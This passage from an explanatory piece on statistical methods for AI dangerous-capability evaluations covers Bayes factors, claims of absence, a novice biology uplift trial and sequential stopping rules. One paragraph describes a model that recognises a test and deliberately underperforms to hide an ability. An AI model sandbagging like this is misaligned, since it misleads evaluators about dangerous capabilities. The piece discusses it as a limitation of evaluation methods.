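In one of the paper's illustrations, a trial is a whole campaign in which an expert tries to get a harmful result from the model. If campaigns succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, one failed campaign gives a Bayes factor of 9 in favor of the model being acceptable. A fixed set of prompts that succeed 0.1% of the time against an unsafe model and 0.05% against an acceptable one would need about 4,400 failures, with no successes, to match this. But if campaigns also succeed 85% of the time against acceptable models, one failure gives a factor of only 1.5, so a high success rate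 against unsafe models does not by itself make a test useful.

An evaluator could easily overstate the evidence by counting every prompt in a campaign as a separate trial. An expert who tries 100 prompts, choosing each one in response to the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with another operator or random seed. In fixed test sets, prompts that share a template also provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts.

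Finding a reference model may be hard at the frontier because there may be no existing model with the capability. A human expert using the same tools could show that the task is possible and that the grader recognises success, but this wouldn't measure q₁ for an AI model. q₀ is also hard to estimate because the evaluator needs a model known to be acceptable. When there is no good estimate, Kaur suggests using an upper limit on q₀, which understates the evidence for safety.

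Even a good reference model doesn't correct for a model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. If the reference model reveals its ability 90% of the time but the model under test hides the same ability, the formula will greatly overstate how strongly a failure indicates that the ability is absent.

Kaur also acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, that the harm rates are assumptions, and that the eight test sets don't all measure the same thing. One measures how often models refuse safe requests. The trials also have to be independent, and the results apply only to the kind of prompt tested, so a model with no failures on one kind of request could still fail constantly on another. Kaur found that two standard sets of harmful prompts differed measurably from ordinary user requests, but had no collection of real attacks to compare them with.

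The grading rule also changes the success rate. A grader who counts partial successes will record more successes, and can rule out a given rate of partial success with a feasible test. Ruling out that rate can be useful evidence if a model has to pass through the partial stage to reach the dangerous one.

Developers also need to allow for the model improving after the test. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that they should show a large margin of safety, because better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) could later make the model more dangerous. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, thinks that confidence in an argument from inability should fall as test results approach the threshold. It is safer to conclude that a model lacks a capability if it fails every task at the first step than if it fails every task at the last.

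### Published claims of absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, abstract on the ICML 2026 website) treats the problem as a one-sided test. The evaluator sets a threshold rate p₀ and observes k successes in n independent trials. The null hypothesis is that the true rate is p₀ or more, and the evaluator has to reject it before claiming that the capability is absent at that rate. This puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety, rather than on the claim of danger as in a standard significance test.

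The p-value is the chance of k or fewer successes at a rate of exactly p₀:

P(X ≤ k) = the sum, for i from 0 to k, of C(n, i) × p₀^i × (1 − p₀)^(n − i)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials succeed. When k is 0, only the term (1 − p₀)^n remains, and the rule of three is derived from it.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and power curves, along with a sequential version that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. They applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones with negative findings were statistically underpowered at the thresholds implied by their policy claims. The abstract doesn't name these evaluations or give their sample sizes, so readers can't tell from it which earlier clearances to doubt. In a constructed example of the problem, an evaluator reports no successes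 in 50 attempts and concludes that a model poses no risk at a threshold of 1%. The upper limit on the model's success rate is 5.8%, and a model with a rate of exactly 1% would have no successes in 50 attempts 61% of the time.

Evaluators often test several capabilities together, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide Bonferroni and Simes corrections for this. With five capabilities, Bonferroni raises the number of failures needed to exclude a 1% success rate from 299 to 459 per capability. The correction is appropriate if the evaluator publishes five separate claims of absence and wants at most a 5% chance that any of them is false. But a developer who clears a model only when all five tests exclude the threshold rate needs no correction. If the model has one of the capabilities, clearing it requires an error on that capability's test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

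### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift trial can have the same problem when few people succeed in either group. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to do tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used non-hazardous materials and ran over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but not AI, and the other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

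The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) achieved this. The one-sided p-value was 0.759, so the trial found no significant uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend following up such results with equivalence tests instead of reporting "no significant difference". The published intervals allow a similar check.

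| Outcome | Success rate with AI / without AI | 95% interval for the ratio | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | −5.2 to 17.8 |
| RNA measurement | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | −5.6 to 13.4 |

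All five intervals exclude the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example and the 30-point uplift in STREAM's example. But for the main outcome, the data don't exclude an uplift above Anthropic's threshold of two. The verdict would be "not crossed" at a threshold of five and "inconclusive" at two.

The cell culture result excludes a twofold uplift because the success rate without AI was too high to double. More than 55% of people succeeded without AI, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been only 1.8. A test for a twofold increase therefore could not have detected uplift on this task.

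Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the control group's observed rate of 6.6%, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling. If AI made no difference at these low rates, a trial would need roughly 460 people per group to have an 80% chance of excluding a twofold uplift with a 95% interval.

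Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks, including an introductory pipetting exercise, in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the main outcome happens to have the same upper end. A log-normal curve fitted to the combined interval gives about a 13% probability that the uplift is more than twofold. With the earlier loss ratio of 20, a developer could clear a model only if that probability were below 4.8%, so this analysis would also be inconclusive at a threshold of two. The researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is another reason for caution.

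The graded results suggest that AI helped people make progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into steps and used an ordinal model to compare how far people got. The posterior probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks. If the prior gave help and hindrance equal probability, these correspond to Bayes factors between about 4 and 27 in favour of help. The Bayes factors come from the same participants, so multiplying them would overstate the evidence. A developer who looked only at the nine people who completed the core tasks would miss this evidence of partial progress.

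The results rule out a fivefold uplift only for these novices using models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, since newer models may be better and people may learn to use them more effectively. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine. The trial also had no equivalent of a reference model, such as a third group with an experienced human tutor, which could have shown whether eight weeks was long enough for even very good help to raise the completion rate.

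## Collecting results until a verdict is reached

Evaluators often can't tell in advance how many results they will need. If a model wins 19 of its first 20 comparisons with experts, it has almost certainly crossed a threshold of 0.5, and another 250 comparisons would be unnecessary. If it wins 22 of 40, the result is inconclusive, and the obvious response is to run more.

Testing a single model can take a million calls. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) gives the example of a test suite with 200 tasks, 1,000 items per task and five repetitions of each item. Some tests also end early for reasons the evaluator doesn't control, such as budget limits or the provider withdrawing the model (*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, 2026).

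### Why repeated looks break a p-value

A significance test at the 5% level limits false alarms to 5% only if the evaluator fixes the number of results beforehand and tests once. Someone who tests repeatedly and stops at the first significant result has several chances to raise a false alarm. The table shows how the false alarm rate rises with the number of tests for a model exactly at the threshold, using a two-sided test at equally spaced points and a normal approximation.

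| Number of looks | Chance of at least one significant result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

If an evaluator keeps checking the results indefinitely as they come in, the chance of a false positive rises to 100%. Extending an inconclusive test also means checking repeatedly, even if the evaluator hadn't planned to.

Group sequential tests, which are common in drug trials, let evaluators check results several times without raising the false-positive rate, because they require stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. In Pocock's popular version, an evaluator who plans five looks needs a p-value below about 0.016 at any one of them, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The test needs about a fifth more results than a fixed-size test if it runs to the end, but it usually stops sooner when there is a real difference.

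Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's method to 206 models on a leaderboard for systems that process images and text. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took only a fifth of the full benchmark, partly because the leaderboard combines 31 datasets, far more than this precision requires. Arviv and colleagues also propose stopping as soon as a score is confidently above or below a threshold, which is closer to what a developer needs. In either case, the evaluator has to set the maximum number of looks in advance, because adding a sixth look after five inconclusive ones breaks the statistical guarantee.

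### Wald's test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a look after every result. The evaluator chooses two exact values, one for a model that has not crossed the threshold and one for a model that has, and calculates the Bayes factor for the second over the first. Statisticians call a Bayes factor for two exact values a likelihood ratio. If α is the acceptable false alarm rate and β the acceptable false clearance rate, then

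- the verdict is "crossed" when the ratio reaches (1 − β) / α;
- it is "not crossed" when the ratio falls to β / (1 − α);
- otherwise, the evaluator collects another result.

Suppose the threshold is a win probability of 0.5 with a margin of 0.1, so the two values are 0.4 and 0.6. With 5% for both errors, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Each win multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and each loss divides it by 1.5. Only the lead matters:

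likelihood ratio = 1.5^(wins − losses)

A lead of seven gives 17.1, which isn't enough, but a lead of eight gives 25.6, so the evaluator stops when either side leads by eight. If the model's true win probability is 0.4 or 0.6, this takes 37 comparisons on average, while a fixed-size test with 5% error rates takes about 65. That is 43% fewer comparisons, similar to the maximum reduction of 40% that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report for their sequential test of absence.

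Wald's test saves even more comparisons when the model is far from the threshold. It needs an average of 13 comparisons for a model with a win probability of 0.8, and 20 for one at 0.7. Models near the threshold take longest, with an average of 64 comparisons at 0.5. About 18% of tests at that value run past 100 comparisons, so an evaluator can't promise a completion date without limiting the number of comparisons.

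The error rates also apply only to models at or beyond the two chosen values. A model with a win probability of 0.55 is above expert level, but the test clears it 17% of the time. The developer has to accept this risk when choosing the margin.

The test also assumes that the results are independent and equally likely to be wins. If the easiest tasks come first, a model could build a lead of eight before it reaches the hard ones. Pilditch therefore recommends a random order, and notes that Inspect, the evaluation software he uses, doesn't shuffle tasks by default.

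The developer can allow different rates for the two errors. If it allows 5% false alarms but only 1% false clearances, the limits become 19.8 and 1/95. The evaluator then concludes that the model has crossed the threshold if it leads by eight wins, but clears it only if the experts lead by 12. A model with a 0.4 chance of winning each comparison takes 56 comparisons on average to finish this test, up from 37.

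This rule could serve as the stopping rule that the registration described earlier still needed. The evaluator might add a maximum of 150 comparisons, after which the result is inconclusive. Such a maximum can't increase either error rate, because it only replaces some definite verdicts with "inconclusive". An evaluation of a model exactly at the threshold would reach the maximum about 19% of the time.

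### Stopping at a Bayes factor cut-off

When both hypotheses are exact values, stopping at a Bayes factor cut-off is the same as Wald's test with different limits. The next table compares three cut-offs for 0.6 against 0.4, each with a matching cut-off in the other direction.

| Cut-off | Lead needed | Wrong verdicts at 0.4 or 0.6 | Average comparisons at 0.4 or 0.6 | Average at 0.5 | Fixed-size test with the same error rate |
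|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8.1% | 25 | 36 | 47 |
| 20 | 8 | 3.8% | 37 | 64 | 76 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.8% | 59 | 144 | 141 |

At a cut-off of 100, the sequential test uses slightly more comparisons on average than a fixed-size test for a model exactly at the threshold, but fewer than half as many for models at 0.4 or 0.6.

The error rates in the table are all below 1 divided by the cut-off, and there is a general reason for this. Suppose the model's true win probability is 0.4. Each comparison multiplies the Bayes factor for 0.6 by 1.5 with probability 0.4 and by 2/3 with probability 0.6. The average multiplier is

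0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1

The Bayes factor therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. If she had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, she could stop there and end with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in fair games. So the chance that the Bayes factor ever reaches a cut-off of k is at most 1/k, however often the evaluator checks it.

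*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) notes that this guarantee holds for every Bayes factor whose null hypothesis is a single distribution, even if the alternative hypothesis covers a range of values. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) extends the guarantee to some null hypotheses with unknown parameters, under conditions on the prior and the stopping rule.

### Why the guarantee fails for "above" against "below"

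The order-constrained test compares two ranges, so its null hypothesis is a range rather than a single value. With a flat prior, three wins in a row give a Bayes factor of 15 in favor of a win rate above 0.5 over one below 0.5. An evaluator with a cut-off of 10 would stop there, even though a model exactly as good as the experts wins its first three comparisons one time in eight.

The table shows what happens if the evaluator uses cut-offs of 10 and 1/10 and runs up to 40 comparisons.

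| True win probability | "Crossed" after one look at 40 | "Crossed" when looking after every comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 7.7% | 34% |

Even the model at 0.4 has a false alarm rate above the 1 in 10 that the guarantee would allow. About half of its false alarms occur when it wins the first three comparisons, so requiring a minimum number of results would reduce them considerably.

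Requiring a minimum number of comparisons doesn't help in the long run if the model is exactly at the threshold. With a flat prior, the posterior probability of "below" is almost the same as a one-sided p-value. The p-value keeps fluctuating as results come in and eventually falls below any positive limit, so the Bayes factor eventually passes any cut-off. An evaluator who stops only for "crossed" is therefore certain to reach that verdict, although it could take an enormous number of comparisons.

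The guarantee still holds on average over the prior. If models below the threshold were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, at most one in ten would ever reach a Bayes factor of 10. But most of those models would be far weaker than experts, and a developer is more likely to run an expensive test on a model that might be close to the threshold.

### How a margin repairs it

The evaluator can restore the guarantee by comparing the two edges of the margin, 0.6 and 0.4, as in Wald's test. For a model with a true win probability of θ, the average multiplier is

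1.5 × θ + (2/3) × (1 − θ)

This is 1 when θ is 0.4 and less than 1 when θ is lower. The games are now fair or unfavourable to the gambler, so every model at or below 0.4 has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching the cut-off. By symmetry, every model at or above 0.6 has at most a 1/k chance of ever being falsely cleared.

Even with a gap between the hypotheses, the evaluator has to compare the values at its edges, because those are the hardest to distinguish. Suppose the evaluator instead compares "above 0.6" with "below 0.4" and spreads the prior evenly within each range. Three straight wins then give a Bayes factor of 34. A model at 0.4 wins its first three comparisons 6.4% of the time, which is more than twice the 1/34 that the guarantee would allow.

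The drawback of this repair is that models between 0.4 and 0.6 can get either verdict. In *Feasibility Determination for Subjective Probability Constraints*, Kim, Andradóttir and colleagues (2026) explicitly count either decision as correct inside such a margin. Their sequential method is for simulated systems, such as a warehouse whose chance of running out of stock must stay below a limit.

Kim and colleagues define the margin as a ratio of odds, which makes it narrower near 0% and 100%. A ratio of 1.5 gives a margin from 40% to 60% around a threshold of 50%, and from about 6.9% to 14.3% around a threshold of 10%. The narrower margin suits rare dangerous outputs better than a fixed margin of 10 percentage points, which would extend down to zero.

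A more cautious developer could put the whole margin below the threshold and test 0.5 against 0.4. With 5% error rates, testing a model at 0.4 then takes roughly 135 comparisons on average instead of 37, because the two values are only half as far apart.

### Tests without a margin

An evaluator can also avoid using a margin by making the exact threshold the null hypothesis. The Bayes factor then compares "above 0.5" with "exactly 0.5", and it was only 2.2 for 26 wins out of 40. For any model at or below 0.5, the chance that this Bayes factor ever reaches k is at most 1/k. A second test, comparing "below 0.5" with "exactly 0.5", gives the same protection for the verdict "not crossed".

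The main drawback is that this method can require many results. A model with a win probability of 0.6 would typically need around 200 comparisons to reach a cut-off of 20, and a model exactly at the threshold would probably never get a verdict. Collecting that many results might be acceptable for an automated test that costs a few cents per result, but not for one that uses expert judges.

Bayes factors with this guarantee are examples of e-values, measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that Wald's test is another example if the evaluator drops the lower limit and stops only to reject the null hypothesis. To keep false alarms below 5%, the evaluator waits until the e-value reaches 20. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* notes that this is valid under any stopping rule,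 including stopping when the budget runs out.

Evaluators can also choose later tests based on earlier results, as an expert looking for weaknesses would. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values to control false alarms when neither the kinds of input nor the order of testing is fixed beforehand.

The corresponding tool for estimates is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance only for a single look planned in advance. With a confidence sequence, the evaluator can check the interval as results come in and give a verdict as soon as the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold.

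Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, construct such sequences using earlier models' results. They predict how likely a new model is to answer each question correctly, then select questions that should narrow the interval quickly. Bad predictions can slow the narrowing. In their experiments on synthetic data, choosing questions at random sometimes worked better than the more elaborate strategies.

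### Does the stopping rule matter?

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo objects that a Bayes factor does not depend on why the evaluator stopped collecting results. She argues that data support a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. A researcher who keeps sampling until the result looks good has run a test that was unlikely to expose a false claim, but the Bayes factor is the same as if the researcher had planned that sample size.

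Mayo doesn't object to sequential testing if the researcher accounts for the repeated looks at the data. She worries about researchers replacing significance tests with Bayes factors in the belief that this removes the problem. She cites the statistician Peter Armitage's observation that, with a flat prior, the posterior probability can match the significance level. When it does, a researcher who samples until the p-value is small will also get a small posterior probability for the null hypothesis, even if it is true.

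Bayesians reply that the evaluator's plans are not evidence about the model. Suppose the model wins 26 of 40 comparisons. The one-sided p-value is 0.040 if the evaluator had planned 40 comparisons, but 0.027 if she had planned to stop at the model's fourteenth loss, which came in the fortieth comparison. The model's results are the same in both cases, and the Bayes factor for "above" over "below" is 33 in both. As *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) explains, the stopping rule affects the probability of the data equally under both hypotheses, so it cancels out of the Bayes factor.

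The second Bayesian argument is that Bayes factors keep their meaning even when the decision to stop depends on the results. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) simulated many experiments, some with a real effect and some without, and stopped them under various rules, including one that stopped when the p-value became small. Among experiments that ended with a given Bayes factor, the ratio of real effects to null effects still closely matched that Bayes factor.

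The simulations measure how often a conclusion is right across many cases drawn from the assumed hypotheses, while Mayo asks how often the procedure would go wrong for a particular true value. With two exact hypotheses, both measures are reassuring, and she accepts the 1/k limit in that case. When the hypotheses are "above" and "below" the threshold, average accuracy can be high even though models near the threshold often get a false alarm.

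For capability thresholds, Mayo's question seems more important. A regulator wants to know how often a rule would clear a model that is slightly too dangerous, and an average that includes very weak models doesn't measure this. Developers also choose when to stop testing, and they have an interest in the verdict. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* treats undisclosed optional stopping as harmless if the researcher reports a Bayes factor, but an outsider would need the stopping rule to calculate the error rates. Mayo recommends reporting how severe the test was alongside the Bayes factor, and a developer could do both with little extra work.

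### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Another way to avoid stopping on a lucky streak is to ignore the verdict and stop once the estimate is precise enough. Optstop, a software package by Pilditch at AISI, fits a Bayesian model to the results and ends testing when the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points. It applies this rule both to repeated attempts at one item and to an AI model's overall result on a task. Testing can also end earlier if the interval has almost stopped narrowing.

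Pilditch tested the package in nine settings, one for each combination of score type (right-or-wrong, graded or continuous) and performance level (low, middling or high). Each setting had about 200 items and ten attempts per item. He ran every planned trial and recorded where optstop would have stopped, then compared the score at that point with the full score. Stopping early would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials, averaging 81%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the early scores differed from the full scores by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

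Stopping early is riskier when successes are rare, because an interval near zero becomes narrow before a success has had much chance to appear. When estimated performance falls below 1%, optstop therefore treats the interval as five times its actual width. In a simplified version with a flat prior and no successes, this raises the number of failures needed to stop from about 70 to about 350. The nine settings didn't test this safeguard because their lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch reports a separate check of it.

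The savings depend on having many attempts to remove, so a test with one attempt per item could save less. Pilditch also found in a simulation that nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. A narrow interval from this model is therefore weaker support for a verdict than its nominal coverage implies.

Stopping at a chosen precision is also a poor rule when the only question is which side of a threshold the model is on. With independent results, a five-point interval takes about 680 comparisons for a model that beats experts 90% of the time, while Wald's test would usually need about ten. For a model that beats experts 49% of the time, the interval would probably still include the 50% threshold when it became narrow enough to stop, so the result would be inconclusive.

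### Requiring precision and a verdict

Kazin (2026), in *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals*, proposes collecting results until the interval is narrow enough and also gives a definite answer. He compares three ways of stopping, using Kruschke's rule with a region of practical equivalence from 0.45 to 0.55. The coin in his 5,000 simulated tests was fair, so the correct answer was that it was practically fair.

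| When testing stops | Median number of tosses | Inconclusive | Wrongly declared unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first definite verdict, after at least 30 tosses | 521 | 2% | 6% |
| When the interval is 0.08 wide | 599 | 62% | 0% |
| When both conditions hold | 627 | 2% | 0% |

Each test could run for up to 1,500 tosses. Adding the second condition to the precision rule cut inconclusive results from 62% to 2%, with a median of only 5% more tosses. Kazin explains that the combined rule works much like the first rule with a larger minimum sample, because it can't reach a verdict until the interval is narrow enough. A minimum of 30 tosses was too small to prevent errors.

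The formula for that minimum is

N = 4 × 1.96² × θ(1 − θ) / width² − 1

which gives 599 for a fair coin and a width of 0.08. For the wider region of 0.4 to 0.6 used in the earlier examples, a proportional width of 0.16 requires about 149 comparisons. That is many more than Wald's test needs, but the evaluator also gets a reasonably precise estimate. When a test stops at the first definite verdict, the observed score tends to exaggerate how far the model is from the threshold.

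The combined rule performs much worse at the edge of the region. When the coin's true probability of heads was 0.55, the rule reached a verdict in only 19% of tests and wrongly declared the coin outside the region in about 10%. Stopping at the first verdict raised that error to about 30%. Kazin tested only yes-or-no results with a flat prior, so the error rates for graded results could differ.

### Choosing what to test next

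An evaluator can also save effort by concentrating on the tasks whose results are least certain. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate success rate for each prompt in a benchmark and counts how many exceed a chosen level, such as 90%. After each result, the method selects the prompt that should most reduce the uncertainty in this count. It therefore gives more further attempts to a prompt that has succeeded nine times out of ten than to one that has failed ten times in a row.

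They compared this with giving every prompt the same number of attempts. On two benchmarks of AI agents, one of household tasks in a text-based simulation and one of web research questions, their method needed 43% to 44% fewer attempts. On MT-Bench, where a judge chose between two models' answers, it needed less than half as many. It saved nothing on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, when the level was a 95% refusal rate. Most refusal rates were so high that nearly every prompt needed many attempts to show whether its rate exceeded 95%. With a level of 80% or lower, the method saved 54% to 84% of the attempts.

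The repeated attempts also showed how reliably the models performed on individual tasks. In a single run, the web research agent answered 17 of 27 questions correctly, but it probably had a success rate above 90% on only six. On MT-Bench, the two models were about equal overall, but one was reliably preferred on 23 of the 80 prompts and the other on about 20. A test of whether the overall win probability exceeds 0.5 would not detect these differences, which would matter to a developer worried about one dangerous kind of task.

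Kher and colleagues also extended the method to graded results, using both the Dirichlet-multinomial and ordinal probit models. In a study with a language model as the judge, it matched the accuracy of equal allocation with 81% to 88% fewer attempts. The method determines where to allocate the next attempt but doesn't set error rates for a capability verdict, so an evaluator would still need to add a stopping rule and evidence cut-offs.

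## Checking how often a rule errs, and what raises its errors

An evaluator can check how often a rule errs before using it, by simulating tests of imaginary models whose abilities she sets herself:

1. Choose a true win probability, such as 0.6.
2. Have a computer generate the wins and losses of a 40-comparison test at that probability.
3. Apply the rule and record the verdict.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count the verdicts.
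5. Do the same for other win probabilities, especially ones near the threshold.

The table shows the results for a threshold of 0.5 and cut-offs of 10 and 1/10. With a flat prior, 25 or more wins out of 40 mean "crossed", and 15 or fewer mean "not crossed".

| True win probability | "Crossed" | Inconclusive | "Not crossed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3% | 56% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 7.7% | 85% | 7.7% |
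| 0.55 | 21% | 77% | 2.0% |
| 0.6 | 44% | 56% | 0.3% |
| 0.7 | 88% | 12% | Below 0.01% |

This rule almost never clears a model with a win probability of 0.6, but more than half of such models get an inconclusive result. A developer who treats "inconclusive" as permission to release would therefore release 56% of all such models without safeguards.

An exact formula gives the same figures here, and simulating 10,000 tests would estimate the 7.7% to within about half a percentage point. Simulation is more useful when no simple formula exists, for example when several results come from the same task, judges make mistakes, or the evaluator looks at the results repeatedly.

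### Comparing a score directly with the threshold

The simplest rule has no inconclusive region. The model has crossed the threshold if its score is above it, and otherwise it hasn't. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, give the example of a benchmark with a threshold of 25% correct answers. The rule treats a score of 24.9% as harmless and one of 25.1% as risky, though few people would.

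A model whose ability is exactly at the threshold will score above it about half the time. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, prove a general version of this for factories. Manufacturers often approve a production process if an index called C_pk is at least 1.33. The index is the distance from the process's average to the nearest permitted limit, divided by three standard deviations. If the true index equals the required value, the chance of approval approaches 50% as the sample grows, so measuring more parts doesn't help.

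More data does narrow the range of abilities for which the verdict is unpredictable. For a threshold of 0.5, a direct comparison gives "crossed" between 10% and 90% of the time when the true win probability is within

0.5 ± 1.28 × 0.5 / √n

This range is 0.40 to 0.60 with 40 comparisons, 0.47 to 0.53 with 400, and 0.49 to 0.51 with 4,000. Making it ten times narrower takes 100 times as many comparisons.

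Manufacturers sometimes deal with this by raising the passing score above the required value to allow for measurement error. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) describes this margin, called a guard band. With a sample of 30 parts, the standard error of C_pk is about 0.19 near 1.33, so with a passing score of about 1.65, a process exactly at 1.33 would pass about 5% of the time. Many processes slightly better than 1.33 would also fail. If an AI evaluator puts a guard band on each side of a threshold, results that fall within the bands are inconclusive.

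### The error rate of a Bayes factor cut-off

With even prior odds, the Bayes factor for "above" over "below" exceeds k when the posterior probability of "below" is less than 1/(k + 1). For a model exactly at the threshold, that probability is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because it behaves almost like a one-sided p-value. The rule therefore gives "crossed" in about one of every k + 1 tests, or 9% of tests for a cut-off of 10. The rate in the 40-comparison example is slightly lower, at 7.7%, because a model can only win a whole number of comparisons.

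If the prior odds of a crossing are uneven, the two error rates at the threshold separate:

chance of "crossed" ≈ 1 / (1 + k × prior odds)

chance of "not crossed" ≈ 1 / (1 + k / prior odds)

This can make a harmless-looking prior dangerous. In the earlier example of graded results, where the threshold was 10% of outputs in the top two grades, the flat prior gave odds of 34.7 to 1 in favour of a crossing. With a cut-off of 10, a large test would clear a model whose true share is exactly 10% about 78% of the time. With 40 outputs, the exact rate is 63%, compared with 8% under the alternative prior that made both hypotheses equally probable.

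The prior leads to many false clearances, even though it strongly favours "crossed", because, as explained earlier, it puts most crossed models far above 10%. An evaluator who simulated the rule before using it would notice the problem without having to work out its cause.

### How many comparisons a test needs

To have an 80% chance of giving "crossed" for a model with win probability θ, a test needs roughly

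n = ((0.5 × z + 0.84 × √(θ(1 − θ))) / (θ − 0.5))²

comparisons. Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/(k + 1), which is 1.34 for a cut-off of 10. The 0.84 comes from the 80%. The table rounds the results to the nearest ten.

| Cut-off | Chance of "crossed" at the threshold | Comparisons needed if θ = 0.6 | Comparisons needed if θ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
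| 3 | 25% | 60 | 230 |
| 10 | 9% | 120 | 470 |
| 20 | 5% | 160 | 630 |
| 100 | 1% | 250 | 1,000 |

Raising the cut-off from 10 to 100 makes errors at the threshold about nine times rarer and takes only about twice as many comparisons. Detecting a smaller crossing requires a much larger increase in comparisons. If a developer runs 120 comparisons, planning for a win probability of 0.6, a model with a win probability of 0.55 will get the verdict "crossed" only about 40% of the time.

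The same numbers apply to clearing a model that is equally far below the threshold. The cost-based rule described earlier required a Bayes factor of 99 to clear a model, so it would need about 250 comparisons to have an 80% chance of clearing a model at 0.4.

### Several results from the same task

These calculations assume independent results. But evaluators often run several comparisons on the same task to save effort, and a model that wins one will probably win the others.

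Suppose that the 26 wins out of 40 came from eight tasks with five comparisons each, and that results on the same task have a correlation of 0.3. For a model that wins half its comparisons overall, this means that two results from one task agree 65% of the time, instead of 50%. The design effect is the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of the score. For m results per task and a correlation of ρ, it is

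1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2

The 40 comparisons therefore contain about as much information as 18 independent ones. If they were independent, the model's 26 wins would be 1.90 standard errors above an even score. Dividing by √2.2 reduces this to 1.28, and the Bayes factor for "above" over "below" falls from about 33 to about 9. With a cut-off of 10, the verdict changes from "crossed" to "inconclusive".

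An evaluator who ignores the clustering will raise too many false alarms. For a model exactly at the threshold, the chance of a "crossed" verdict rises from 7.7% to about 17%. The chance of a "not crossed" verdict rises by the same amount, so a model just above the threshold is also more likely to be wrongly declared "not crossed".

To solve the problem, the evaluator needs new tasks rather than more repeats of the same ones. Even an unlimited number of comparisons on eight tasks would be only as informative as 8 / 0.3, or about 27, independent comparisons.

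For difficult agentic tasks, the correlation can be much higher than 0.3. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary describes results on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, in which models solved some tasks every time and others never. A statistical model that allowed more variation in the success rate fitted these results better. If the correlation is 0.9, ten attempts at a task are worth about 1.1 independent attempts.

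### A hierarchical model

The design effect is a rough correction that works best when every task has the same number of results. Luettgau and colleagues developed HiBayES for messier data, in which repeated attempts belong to questions, questions belong to subjects, and subjects belong to broader domains. For pairwise results on a set of tasks, a simple model of this kind is

log-odds of winning on task j = μ + uⱼ

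where μ describes the typical task and uⱼ is how much easier or harder task j is for the model. The uⱼ have a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation that the evaluator estimates from the data. Each task's estimate uses its own results and borrows some information from the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. To get the Bayes factor, the evaluator draws many values of μ and the standard deviation from the prior and posterior, calculates the average win probability for each draw, and finds the share above the threshold.

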